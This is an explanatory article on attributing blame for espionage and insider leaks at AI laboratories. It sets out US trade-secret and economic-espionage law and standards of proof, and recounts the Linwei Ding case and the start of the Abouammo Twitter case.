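# Assigning blame for espionage and insider leaks in AI research

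## Espionage, leaks and the meaning of blame

Espionage and insider leaks in AI research take confidential information out of an organisation that develops artificial intelligence, often through an insider. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the organisation's premises, systems or information, including contractors. Assigning blame means working out who took the information, for whose benefit, and how much fault lies with each person or body involved. For example, an engineer at an AI laboratory might copy confidential files to a private account and, over the following months, talk to investors abroad about starting a company there. The engineer has clearly broken a duty to the employer, but the copying alone doesn't establish whether the engineer was working for a foreign government, whether the investors knew where the technology came from, or whether the laboratory should have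 noticed sooner.

Most of the documented cases are American, so US law supplies most of the definitions and tests.

### What a laboratory has to lose

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, points out that a thief with the weights has a working capability immediately and can adapt it without further research. The thief still needs computers to run the model but avoids the cost of training it.

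A stolen training method gives the thief an advantage in building every later model, but no model to run. To use it, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them. The advantage can be large. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rate some methods as more valuable than any single model. Methods are also harder to guard than weights, which a laboratory can lock up as a file on a few servers. Methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and the shortest ones can leak through an overheard phone call. Some lose their advantage within weeks because another laboratory has the same idea. This makes blame harder to assign, because a rival with the same method may have stolen it or developed it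 independently, and a conversation leaves no download log to check.

Designs for chips and data centres are useful mainly to someone who can build the hardware. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release on the January 2026 verdict against Linwei Ding, lists examples such as the architecture of Google's own AI chips, the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The value of such documents can be disputed even when the copying is not. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, a defence expert told the jury that nobody could replicate Google's technology from them, while prosecution experts testified on their value to rivals and to China.

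A laboratory's plans for what to release, buy or build, and when, are most valuable to a competitor who can react in time, and they lose most of their value once the laboratory announces them. People often discuss plans before anyone writes them down, so a hidden microphone, such as the one described in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), might pick up information that no stolen file contains.

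### Espionage, theft, leaks, whistleblowing and accidents

American law on espionage and leaks starts with the trade secret. Under *Title 18* of the US Code, the federal criminal code, almost any business, technical or scientific information qualifies if it has economic value because it is secret and its owner has taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret. Under the Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, a trade secret can include facts that an employee has only memorised.

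Under the US Code, trade-secret theft means taking a trade secret for gain. Economic espionage means taking one while "intending or knowing" that this will benefit a foreign government, its agent or an entity it controls. The maximum prison term is ten years for theft and fifteen for espionage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*.

Espionage has a looser meaning in everyday speech, where it covers both spying on military secrets and one firm spying on another. Even Title 18 lists "espionage" with theft and bribery among the improper ways to obtain a trade secret, whether or not a foreign government is involved. When a news story calls a case espionage, the word may refer to a charge under the economic espionage statute, or it may mean only that someone acted secretly.

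A leak is any unauthorised release of confidential information, whatever the motive and whoever receives it. Briefing a rival over dinner is a leak, and so is posting a screenshot to impress friends. Whistleblowing is disclosure meant to expose wrongdoing or danger. To the company it may look like any other leak, but the law can treat it differently. Section 1833(b) of Title 18 protects a person who passes a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. It doesn't protect someone who gives the same document to a newspaper.

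Accidental exposure involves no intention to disclose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count employees who accidentally reveal information in casual conversation or conference talks among the major risks, and one that technical controls can't remove. However, under US Code definitions, a person who uses a trade secret knowing that it reached them by mistake may be liable for misappropriation, the term for wrongly acquiring, disclosing or using one.

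One act can fall under several of these descriptions. Suppose a researcher believes that a laboratory has concealed a dangerous flaw in a model, and sends a journalist a folder of documents that prove it. The folder also contains the recipe for training the model, in a file the researcher never opened, and a state-owned competitor abroad reads the recipe when the newspaper publishes it. The researcher has leaked the whole folder, blown the whistle about the flaw, and exposed the recipe by accident. A foreign state has gained, but the researcher has not committed economic espionage, because that offence depends on what the taker intended or knew, and the researcher neither intended nor knew that the competitor would benefit.

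### Who did it, for whom, and how blameworthy they are

Accounts of these cases often merge the questions of attribution and culpability, which need separate answers. Attribution is a finding by a court, government, company or analyst of who carried out an act and on whose behalf. Culpability is how blameworthy someone is for the act, which depends on what that person did and what they knew or intended. Computer logs may show whose account copied a folder without showing why it was copied.

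"For whom" is also ambiguous, because the party that gains from a theft may not be the party that ordered it. Vince Chhabria, the judge in the Ding case, held that the espionage statute does not require a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, the news site PYMNTS reported. An engineer could therefore be guilty of economic espionage for a government that never asked for anything, does not know the engineer exists, and has so far done nothing.

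There are four candidates for blame, and the most obvious is the person who took the files. How much blame that person deserves depends mostly on what they knew and intended. An employee tricked by an impostor into sending a document is far less to blame than one who sold it.

A company that receives a secret is at fault if it knew, or had reason to know, that someone obtained the secret by improper means. Independent discovery and reverse engineering (taking a product apart to learn how it works) are lawful, so owning similar technology does not by itself prove wrongdoing. Governments can also sanction companies without a trial. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) cites a January 2023 US law that covers foreign parties "benefiting from" significant theft as well as those who engage in it.

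Under the rules of international law known as state responsibility, a foreign state is to blame only if the conduct counts as its own. A theft doesn't become a government's act because the thief hoped to please that government, or because he sold the material to a firm in its territory. As The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* puts it, "A commercial recipient in China is not the government of China." State-owned companies are harder to classify. American prosecutors brought their first economic espionage case against a Chinese state-owned company, the Pangang Group, but dropped it without explanation in July 2026, a week into the trial, according to *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley. The case therefore produced no verdict to guide later ones.

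The laboratory may also be to blame if it guarded its secrets badly, though this is seldom a crime. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) notes that prosecutors did not charge Google over Ding's copying, and that the company has said it cooperated with them. A victim's carelessness does not normally excuse the thief either, but trade-secret law makes an exception. Information is legally a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable measures to protect it, so a thief can escape a charge of trade-secret theft if the laboratory's security was poor enough.

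Blaming one of the four doesn't reduce the blame the others deserve. An engineer may be fully guilty of theft while the laboratory is negligent and the receiving company dishonest.

### How sure an accuser has to be

American courts require more certainty when a mistake would do more harm. Police need probable cause to arrest someone. In search-warrant cases, the Supreme Court has described this as a "fair probability", and an early ruling adds that it takes less evidence than a conviction; Justia's *Probable Cause* collects both. Appeals courts disagree about whether police need probable cause for the suspect's state of mind. *Probable Cause Means Probable Cause*, a law-journal article, counts four federal circuits that require probable cause for every element of an offence, including intent, while others require it for only some. Depending on the court, an arrest may therefore provide very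 little evidence of why the suspect acted.

A laboratory that sues a former employee or a rival must prove its case on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call a preponderance of the evidence. The Ninth Circuit's *1.6 Burden of Proof* defines this as showing that the claim is "more probably true than not true". A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* defines this as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt. It need not remove all possible doubt, but jurors may doubt guilt because of a gap in the evidence.

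Seltzer, Canan and colleagues (2016), in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, asked 124 judges at training conferences between 2007 and 2012 to express legal standards as percentages. The averages were 49.7 per cent for probable cause, 54.4 for the balance of probabilities and 90.1 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges largely agreed on the two trial standards, but on probable cause roughly a fifth of them gave 30 per cent or less and about a tenth gave more than 70. It was a convenience sample, and only three of the judges sat in federal courts, which hear economic espionage cases. Still, the survey suggests that the same evidence could justify an arrest before one judge and not before another.

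Intelligence agencies use a different system. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the directive from the office that oversees the US agencies, separates how likely something is from how much confidence an analyst has in the basis for that judgement. "Likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99. Confidence depends on the reasoning and on the quality and quantity of the sources. Analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An agency can have high confidence that something is only likely. Most agencies rate confidence as high, moderate or low. The National Intelligence University found that they gave most weight to the quality of the sourcing but otherwise disagreed on the criteria for choosing a level. "High confidence" may therefore mean slightly different things at different agencies, and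 it does not mean proof beyond reasonable doubt at any of them.

The evidence against the engineer who copied the files might make it 97 per cent likely that the engineer took trade secrets for gain, and 60 per cent likely that the engineer meant to benefit a foreign government. (These figures only show the logic. Courts don't calculate like this, and the Supreme Court has said that probable cause can't be reduced to percentages.) Police can then arrest the engineer for either offence, and the laboratory wins its civil suit. A jury should convict on theft and acquit on economic espionage, while an intelligence analyst can properly write from the same material that the engineer "likely" meant to help a foreign government. These findings are consistent, because the acquittal doesn't show that the engineer had no such aim. The likelihood is still 60 per cent, which is too low to justify imprisonment.

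In August 2026, Reuters reported, Judge Chhabria let Ding's seven convictions for theft stand but threw out seven for economic espionage, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the Chinese government would benefit. Timing was part of the difficulty, as the judge had said at an earlier hearing that it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April from what Ding did in September or October, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

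### States, companies, passports and ancestry

"China took it" or "the Saudis were behind it" can mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. A state is the lasting legal body that signs treaties and bears responsibility under international law. A government is the people and offices that run the state at a given time. A company is a legal person separate from both, even when the state owns shares in it. Under US Code definitions, a company is a foreign instrumentality only if a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates it, so having a head office in Shanghai is not enough.

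Nationality is a person's legal tie to a state, and citizenship is full membership of that state, including political rights. The two nearly always coincide, but people born in American Samoa, for example, are US nationals and not US citizens. Ethnicity refers to shared ancestry, language and culture, and creates no legal tie to any government. An engineer born in California to parents from Taiwan may be ethnically Chinese, hold only US citizenship, and have had no dealings with the Chinese government.

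The accusation over the OpenAI recording device shows how easily claims about nationality and government affiliation can be confused. The US Department of Justice headline of October 2026 gave the suspect's nationality. In November, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reported an alleged affiliation with the Saudi government, a further claim that the suspect's nationality doesn't prove.

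The US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Standard Closing Criminal Jury Instructions* (2024) direct jurors not to let anyone's race or "national ancestry" influence them. That warning applies to the verdict and comes too late to affect whom investigators chose to look at.

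## When taking AI secrets becomes economic espionage

In the US federal criminal code, section 1832 covers trade-secret theft and section 1831 covers economic espionage. The physical acts are the same, and the offences differ mainly in what the person intended or knew, so an engineer who copies a folder of chip designs may have broken either section, both or neither. The elements below follow the charges in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. The maximum penalties are those Reuters gives for each count.

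| | Trade-secret theft (section 1832) | Economic espionage (section 1831) |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Knowingly taking, copying, sending, receiving or possessing a trade secret without authorisation | The same |
| Benefit | The taker intends an economic benefit for someone other than the owner | The taker intends or knows that the offence will benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
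| Harm | The taker intends or knows that the offence will injure the owner | No such element |
| Commerce | The secret relates to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce | No such element |
| Maximum penalty | 10 years and $250,000 | 15 years and $5 million |

Economic espionage requires a link to a foreign government, but it drops some of what prosecutors must prove for theft. Suppose an engineer gives a secret to a foreign ministry out of loyalty, for no money, and the ministry wants it only for military planning. Nobody gains economically, so the theft charge might fail while the espionage charge succeeds. Prosecutors can also charge both offences over the same documents, as they did with Ding.

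The words "intending or knowing" give prosecutors two ways to prove the foreign benefit. An engineer who sells a stolen chip design to a defence ministry to pay off a mortgage may not care whether the ministry grows stronger, but knowing that it will gain from the design is enough to meet the requirement.

Under section 1839, a foreign instrumentality can be an agency, institution or company that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. Any one of these ties is enough, and the definition sets no minimum shareholding. A university run by a ministry could qualify, as could a property developer owned by a city. The offence is therefore broader than the word "espionage" suggests, since it can cover a thief who intends to help a state-owned company but never deals with an intelligence service. In such a case, prosecutors must also prove the company's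 tie to the foreign government.

### How Ding copied the files

Ding, a Chinese national who had moved to California at 23, joined Google in May 2019. He wrote software for the data centres where Google links thousands of chips into supercomputers, and the job gave him access to confidential documents about their design.

Ding pasted text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded the PDFs to a personal cloud account. A Google security engineer testified that pasting removed the labels the company's monitoring software relied on, and Google noticed nothing for about eighteen months. According to The Wire China's account of the trial, which draws on the exhibits, Ding converted and uploaded 129 files on 21 May 2022. By July he had uploaded nearly 600, of which prosecutors counted 55 as trade secrets. Prosecutors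 told the jury that a second batch followed in 2023, around the time Ding was starting a company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*.

Published figures for the size of the theft range from about 2,000 pages to about 14,000, depending on whether they include everything Ding uploaded or only the alleged trade secrets. Prosecutors said that he uploaded 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, and alleged that 105 of them, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. The smaller figure is the better measure of the alleged crime, since much of the other material was confidential but not part of the charges.

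Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since 2020. In May 2022, the month the uploads began, he had a video job interview with Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up backed by the payments company Ant Group. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, and he accepted without telling Google.

That August, Yuan asked Ding whether he knew Google's internal document library and could describe it to Rongshu's engineers. Ding replied that he knew it completely but would rather wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but knowledge was not, once a person had left the job. He was wrong about the law, which protects memorised secrets too. The exchange is still useful evidence of his state of mind because it shows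 he knew the documents themselves were off limits, though it doesn't show that he had a government in mind.

### Zhisuan and its state partners

Ding spent the winter of 2022–23 in China, helping Rongshu raise money. After the release of ChatGPT, he and Yuan planned a business, Zhisuan ("smart computing"), that would link large numbers of AI chips into a computer able to train a language model. In April 2023 they pitched it to IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures, and all three declined to invest. Ding left Rongshu later that month.

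Now acting alone, Ding applied on Zhisuan's behalf on 30 May to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. Prosecutors said he deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. They said he sent the firm a video that presented Google's technology as his own product, and listed as a referee a Google vice-president he had never met, with an email address that Ding controlled. MiraclePlus accepted him in August and agreed in November to invest in return for 7 per cent of Zhisuan.

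Ding began dealing with state bodies that autumn. He incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in October and, with a staff of three, looked for partners. In early November he told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan if MiraclePlus took part. The next day he met officials of a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing. Zhisuan also agreed with a research institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology to apply together for public research projects. When Ding presented the company to investors in Beijing on 24 November, his list of prospective customers included the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a government ministry's think tank. In his slides, he offered to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform for Chinese conditions.

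Around the start of December Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai's Xuhui district. Chinese authorities use such programmes to attract researchers from abroad with salaries, grants and laboratory space. In his application he promised to "help China to have computing power infrastructure capabilities" that matched the best in the world, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage And Theft*. That was the closest Ding came to stating a patriotic purpose. But people who apply for public money tend to describe their plans in the funder's terms, so the promise is fairly weak evidence of why he wanted it. An internal Zhisuan memo of 14 December is more concrete, naming government agencies and universities as customers the company meant to serve.

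### December 2023

On 2 December, while in China, Ding uploaded more files from his work laptop to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator on 8 December that he wanted a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. By then he had asked an intern to scan Ding's badge at the office so that he would seem to be in California.

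Ding also downloaded his earlier uploads from his cloud account to his own computer that month. He resigned on 26 December, with a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Google learned of his Beijing presentation on about 29 December and cut off his access. The FBI searched his house on 6 January 2024.

This conduct shows that Ding knew Google would object. It is weak evidence of whom he meant to benefit, because someone hiding a private business from an employer would have told the same lies. On the day of the search, Ding told the agents that he took notes only for his career and had not tried to sell anything. The jury never heard this explanation because the US District Court for the Northern District of California excluded the interview in its *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress*. The agents had obtained his statements in violation of the *Miranda* rule, which requires police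 to warn suspects in custody of their rights. The court allowed the evidence from his devices.

### The 2025 ruling on what prosecutors had to prove

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with fourteen counts. They had sorted the documents into seven categories, such as chip designs and networking software, and charged each once as theft and once as economic espionage.

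Ding asked Judge Vince Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored the theft and that he had disclosed nothing to one. Chhabria refused, rejecting the sponsorship argument and holding that prosecutors didn't have to show that anyone received the secrets, according to Courthouse News Service's *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He also read "benefit" to include a foreign government's reputational, strategic or tactical gains, because section 1831, unlike section 1832, doesn't specify that the benefit must be economic.

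In the same ruling, Chhabria warned prosecutors about some of their theories of intent. He accepted that a plan to sell services to public universities and city governments was enough to take the charges to trial, but he was much more doubtful about the theories that rested on Ding's knowledge of Chinese AI policy and his supposed wish to advance it. Those would work only if prosecutors proved an intended or known benefit to the Chinese government, and not "solely China as a country or Ding's own economic interests". A founder may start an AI company that benefits a country's engineers, customers and investors without considering the government at all.

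At a hearing that April, Chhabria also said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, Law360 reported. The remark had no legal effect. At trial, the prosecutor Casey Boome told jurors that starting a business in China or wanting China to succeed is not a crime, and that Ding's crime was building his business on technology he had stolen.

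### The trial and the defence's account of the files

Ding's trial lasted eleven days in January 2026. The defence said the files were personal notes that Ding, a diligent note-taker, kept to remember his work. His notes app also held a summary of a self-help book and advice to himself on getting along with colleagues. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the alleged secrets to anybody, or even opened the files after uploading them. In his closing argument, Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo said, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them."

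The defence also argued that the documents were not trade secrets, because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. More than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents, some carried no confidentiality notice, and some of the contents had already appeared in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). Prosecutors cited Google's badge checks, activity logs, employment contracts and training. Their experts testified that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Prosecutors also linked the copying to the business, telling jurors that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail.

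On 29 January, after about three hours, the jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts. Jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents qualified as secrets, and the defence later said that they did not find 97 of the 112 alleged secrets proven (MLex, *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial*, 2026). If that count is right, the convictions rest on a small share of the secrets prosecutors alleged.

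Ding then asked for an acquittal or a new trial, arguing in part that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury. *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks* (Eslinger, 2026) reported that Chhabria rejected this argument in June. On 29 June, Chhabria upheld the theft convictions, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the order. Fondo's point that Ding never used the files did not overturn the theft convictions, because theft requires that the defendant intend an economic benefit, whether or not he achieves it. Chhabria left the espionage counts for a later decision.

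### Why evidence from the autumn could not prove intent in April

A theft is economic espionage only if the thief has the required intent or knowledge when he takes the secret. If Ding had copied the files in April only to start a private company, and had not thought of state customers until October, he would have committed theft but not economic espionage, because he took nothing new once he had that state of mind.

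All fourteen counts cover early June 2022 to 17 April 2023, but the evidence about state bodies dated from September to December 2023. At a hearing in May 2026, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to conclude from Ding's dealings in November 2023 that he had meant to benefit those bodies that spring, according to Courthouse News Service's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

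The prosecution's main reply was that Ding's plan predated the meetings. Boome argued in June that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived it "even as far back as May 2022", when the uploads began, and carried it out later, Courthouse News reported. The argument has some merit, because people do carry out old plans and courts routinely infer intent from later conduct. But Ding's circumstances had changed too much in between for that inference to be convincing here. In May 2022 he was hoping for a job at Rongshu, and Zhisuan did not exist. In April 2023 he was still working with Yuan and pitching to venture-capital firms. He turned to Lingang and the Chongqing zone only after those firms had rejected him and he had left Rongshu. A jury could guess that he had state customers in mind all along, but the known sequence of events fits someone who took whatever backing he could find.

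Prosecutors also relied on the downloads of December 2023, when Ding was undoubtedly dealing with state bodies. At the May hearing they called the uploads and downloads two instances of the same crime, and in June they described them as a single continuing course of conduct. Chhabria doubted that moving already stolen files to a different device could be a second theft. He also told prosecutors that they had never presented the downloads to the jury as a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed the problem at trial "with a few sentences".

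Prosecutors might also have closed the gap by charging possession at a later date. Section 1831 covers possessing a secret known to be stolen, and the indictment included possession, but only for the same period ending in April. A charge of possession in November 2023 would have linked the stolen files to the evidence about state partners. But a court might have objected that stealing a secret and then keeping it is one crime, not two.

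On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. Nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

### Benefiting a government and making money from it

In the acquittal, Chhabria also distinguished between intending to make money from a government and intending to benefit it. At most, he wrote, the evidence suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Someone with that intent may not care whether the government benefits.

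The distinction is clearest for grants and subsidies. A founder who collects a talent-programme grant and never builds anything profits from the government but leaves it worse off. The distinction is less clear for sales. If Ding had expected to deliver a working supercomputer to a state-owned company, he would have known that the company would benefit, and under section 1831 that knowledge is enough, even if his motive was selfish. Chhabria himself accepted in a 2025 ruling that a plan to serve state bodies was a sufficient basis for the charge. If prosecutors had shown that Ding had such a plan in April 2023, his wish to get rich would have been a poor defence. Timing therefore seems the stronger ground for the acquittal.

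Ding's lack of success may also have counted in his favour. The ruling used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Adams and Brown (2026) conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, a commentary for lawyers, that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent. Disorganised conduct is poor evidence of a scheme laid eighteen months earlier, although a hopeless plan can still be sincere. A founder without a working product can also hardly know that it will benefit a government.

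### The sentence and the appeals

For the seven remaining theft convictions, the defence asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution. It argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show Ding intended any, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026). His lawyers relied on the judge's finding that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed unable to get his company started.

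On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). The much larger fines in earlier coverage are the maximums the law allows. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who took self-driving-car secrets from Google and had no alleged link to a foreign government, was sentenced to 18 months in prison in 2020.

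The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors normally can't appeal a jury's acquittal, but they can appeal when a judge overrides a guilty verdict, because an appeals court can restore the verdict without a second trial. The legal test gives them some hope, since a judge may discard a verdict only if no rational jury could have reached it. To win, they would have to show that jurors could reasonably conclude that Ding already had his plan for state partners during the months when he made the uploads.

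### Sanctions without an espionage conviction

On 19 October 2026, two months after the acquittal, the State Department imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding. They are Zhisuan and four entities linked to MiraclePlus: its management company, two of its investment funds and a company that one of the funds owns. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt, China Money Network reported.

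The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress and the President Act to Protect America's Intellectual Property* (2023) explains that the president must identify a foreign party that has knowingly engaged in, or benefited from, significant theft of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also be reasonably likely to result in, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. A party that gave significant support to such a theft can face sanctions too. The law doesn't require a benefit to a foreign government or a criminal conviction, so the sanctions don't contradict the acquittal or show that Chhabria was wrong. The government first used the law in February 2026, against a Russian national and two companies,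 according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

Zhisuan's knowledge is easy to show because its founder and chief executive was the thief. The State Department said that the company had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" thefts on or after 5 January 2023, a period that includes the uploads of spring 2023 but not those of 2022. A significant threat is harder to show, because the judge saw in the trial record a feeble venture that never used the files. However, the standard covers likely future harm, and the department didn't have to persuade a jury.

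The case against MiraclePlus is less obvious. The State Department cited the seed money that the firm gave Zhisuan in exchange for a stake. Yet prosecutors had told the jury that Ding tricked MiraclePlus with a false referee and a misleading video. The firm certainly knew that he was using his work at Google as a selling point, since its own write-up of his presentation advertised it. But the department's published reasons don't show that the firm knew he had copied the designs of the supercomputers he used to build there.

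China's commerce ministry called the sanctions egregious and promised "necessary measures". It also said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, although the sanctions concerned one engineer's theft and the firms connected to him.

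## When an insider is acting for a foreign government

The espionage charges against Ding were based on his intentions rather than on any request from an official. In other cases, a government is involved before anything is taken, and each side's blame depends on how the insider and the government became connected.

### Recruits, sellers, volunteers and compatriots

An insider is most clearly acting for a state when an official recruits and directs them. For example, an intelligence officer asks an engineer at an AI laboratory for a particular training method, and the engineer copies it and sends it. The best evidence is a request followed by matching behaviour, such as a message naming a file that the engineer opens two days later without a work reason. This engineer knows whom the theft will benefit and has agreed to use a trusted position to serve a government for as long as the job lasts.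 This is among the most blameworthy kinds of insider theft, and the government that asked for the file shares the blame.

Payment after a theft is often easier to prove, because banks keep records, but it is weaker evidence that a government directed the theft. An engineer might take a method to start a company, fail, and sell the method to a ministry a year later. The payment shows that the ministry wanted the method but doesn't show that it asked anyone to steal it. An investigator who suspects an earlier arrangement would look for signs that the engineer expected the money, such as an old conversation about price. The sale is also a separate offence, so the engineer can commit economic espionage by knowingly selling to the ministry, even if the original copying was ordinary theft.

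Volunteers approach a government unasked. In these cases, the evidence shows that the insider made first contact, for example by emailing an embassy or offering samples, with no earlier request from any official. A volunteer is at least as blameworthy as a recruit, because nobody had to persuade them. The government has done nothing wrong until it accepts the offer.

Being a citizen of a foreign country isn't conduct, so it can't add to anyone's blame. It also doesn't help show that someone acted for that country's government unless something else connects them to it. This is true even when a government claims a right to its citizens' help, as China does in its National Intelligence Law, because a demand made of a whole population isn't evidence that a particular engineer complied.

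An insider's relationship with a foreign government can change over time. Someone who volunteers in spring may be taking instructions by autumn, and may be threatened if they try to stop. Investigators therefore need to date each contact and payment.

### Coercion

Suppose an official threatens to imprison the engineer's brother in their home country unless the engineer hands over the training method by the end of the month. Coercion like this is the hard case because proof of the threat makes it more certain that the theft was for the state, and makes the state more blameworthy, but also makes the engineer less blameworthy.

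How much a threat reduces the engineer's blame depends on what the official threatened, how believable the threat was, what the engineer handed over, and what alternatives the engineer had. A credible threat to torture a parent would excuse almost anyone for sending a staff directory, but a hint that a cousin might miss a promotion would hardly excuse sending the weights of a laboratory's best model.

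American criminal law excuses people under duress only in narrow circumstances. Broadly, the defendant must have faced an immediate threat of death or serious injury to themselves or someone such as a relative, had good reason to believe it, and had no reasonable way out. The defendant normally also has to prove that this is more likely true than not. Threats against families abroad seldom meet this standard because they tend to be vague and slow. For example, police might visit a family to ask how their son in California is doing. An engineer in San Francisco also seems to have a way out, by telling the FBI or the laboratory's security staff.

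Reporting the threat protects the engineer much better than it protects the brother, who may be arrested because of it. An engineer whose visa depends on the job may also expect to lose both by admitting to contact with a foreign intelligence service. So the legal test seems harsher than most people's moral judgement would be. But there is a reasonable argument for the test, because anyone with relatives in an authoritarian country could claim to have been threatened, and an American court can rarely check. A judge can still take a lesser threat into account at sentencing, which suits coercion better than a verdict does because a sentence can reflect degrees of blame.

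A claim of coercion is more believable if relatives wrote about police visits at the time, or if the engineer stalled, sent worthless files or went to security before getting caught. Accepting gifts and offering more than the official asked for would count against the claim. Taking money doesn't by itself disprove coercion, because a frightened person may not dare to refuse it.

### Acting as an unregistered foreign agent

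Section 951 of Title 18 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the Attorney General, so prosecutors don't need to prove that anyone took a trade secret. An agent is someone who agrees to operate there "subject to the direction or control" of a foreign government or official. *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022) held that the defendant must also know that the person giving directions is a foreign official. The law exempts people engaged in a lawful commercial transaction, so a consultant with an honest contract to advise a foreign ministry is not committing this crime.

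Section 951 depends on a person's relationship with a foreign government, while section 1831 covers trade secret theft that the person intends or knows will benefit one. An engineer who mails stolen chip designs to a ministry that never replies may have committed economic espionage, but isn't the ministry's agent because there was no agreement to act for it. If an engineer instead reports on colleagues' politics at a foreign official's request, that engineer may be an unregistered agent even if no trade secrets are involved.

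### Ahmad Abouammo at Twitter

The order concerned Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen who managed Twitter's partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa from November 2013 to May 2015. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, and his job included helping Saudi celebrities and officials with their accounts. The case shows what evidence of working for a government can look like, though it had nothing to do with AI.

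In June 2014 Abouammo met Bader Binasaker, a close adviser to Mohammed bin Salman, whose father was then crown prince. They met again in London that December, and Binasaker gave him a watch worth about $42,000, although Twitter barred gifts above $100. According to prosecutors, they also discussed @mujtahidd, an anonymous account with a large following that criticised the royal family. About a week later Abouammo looked up the account in an internal tool that displayed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. He did so again on six more days over the next ten weeks.

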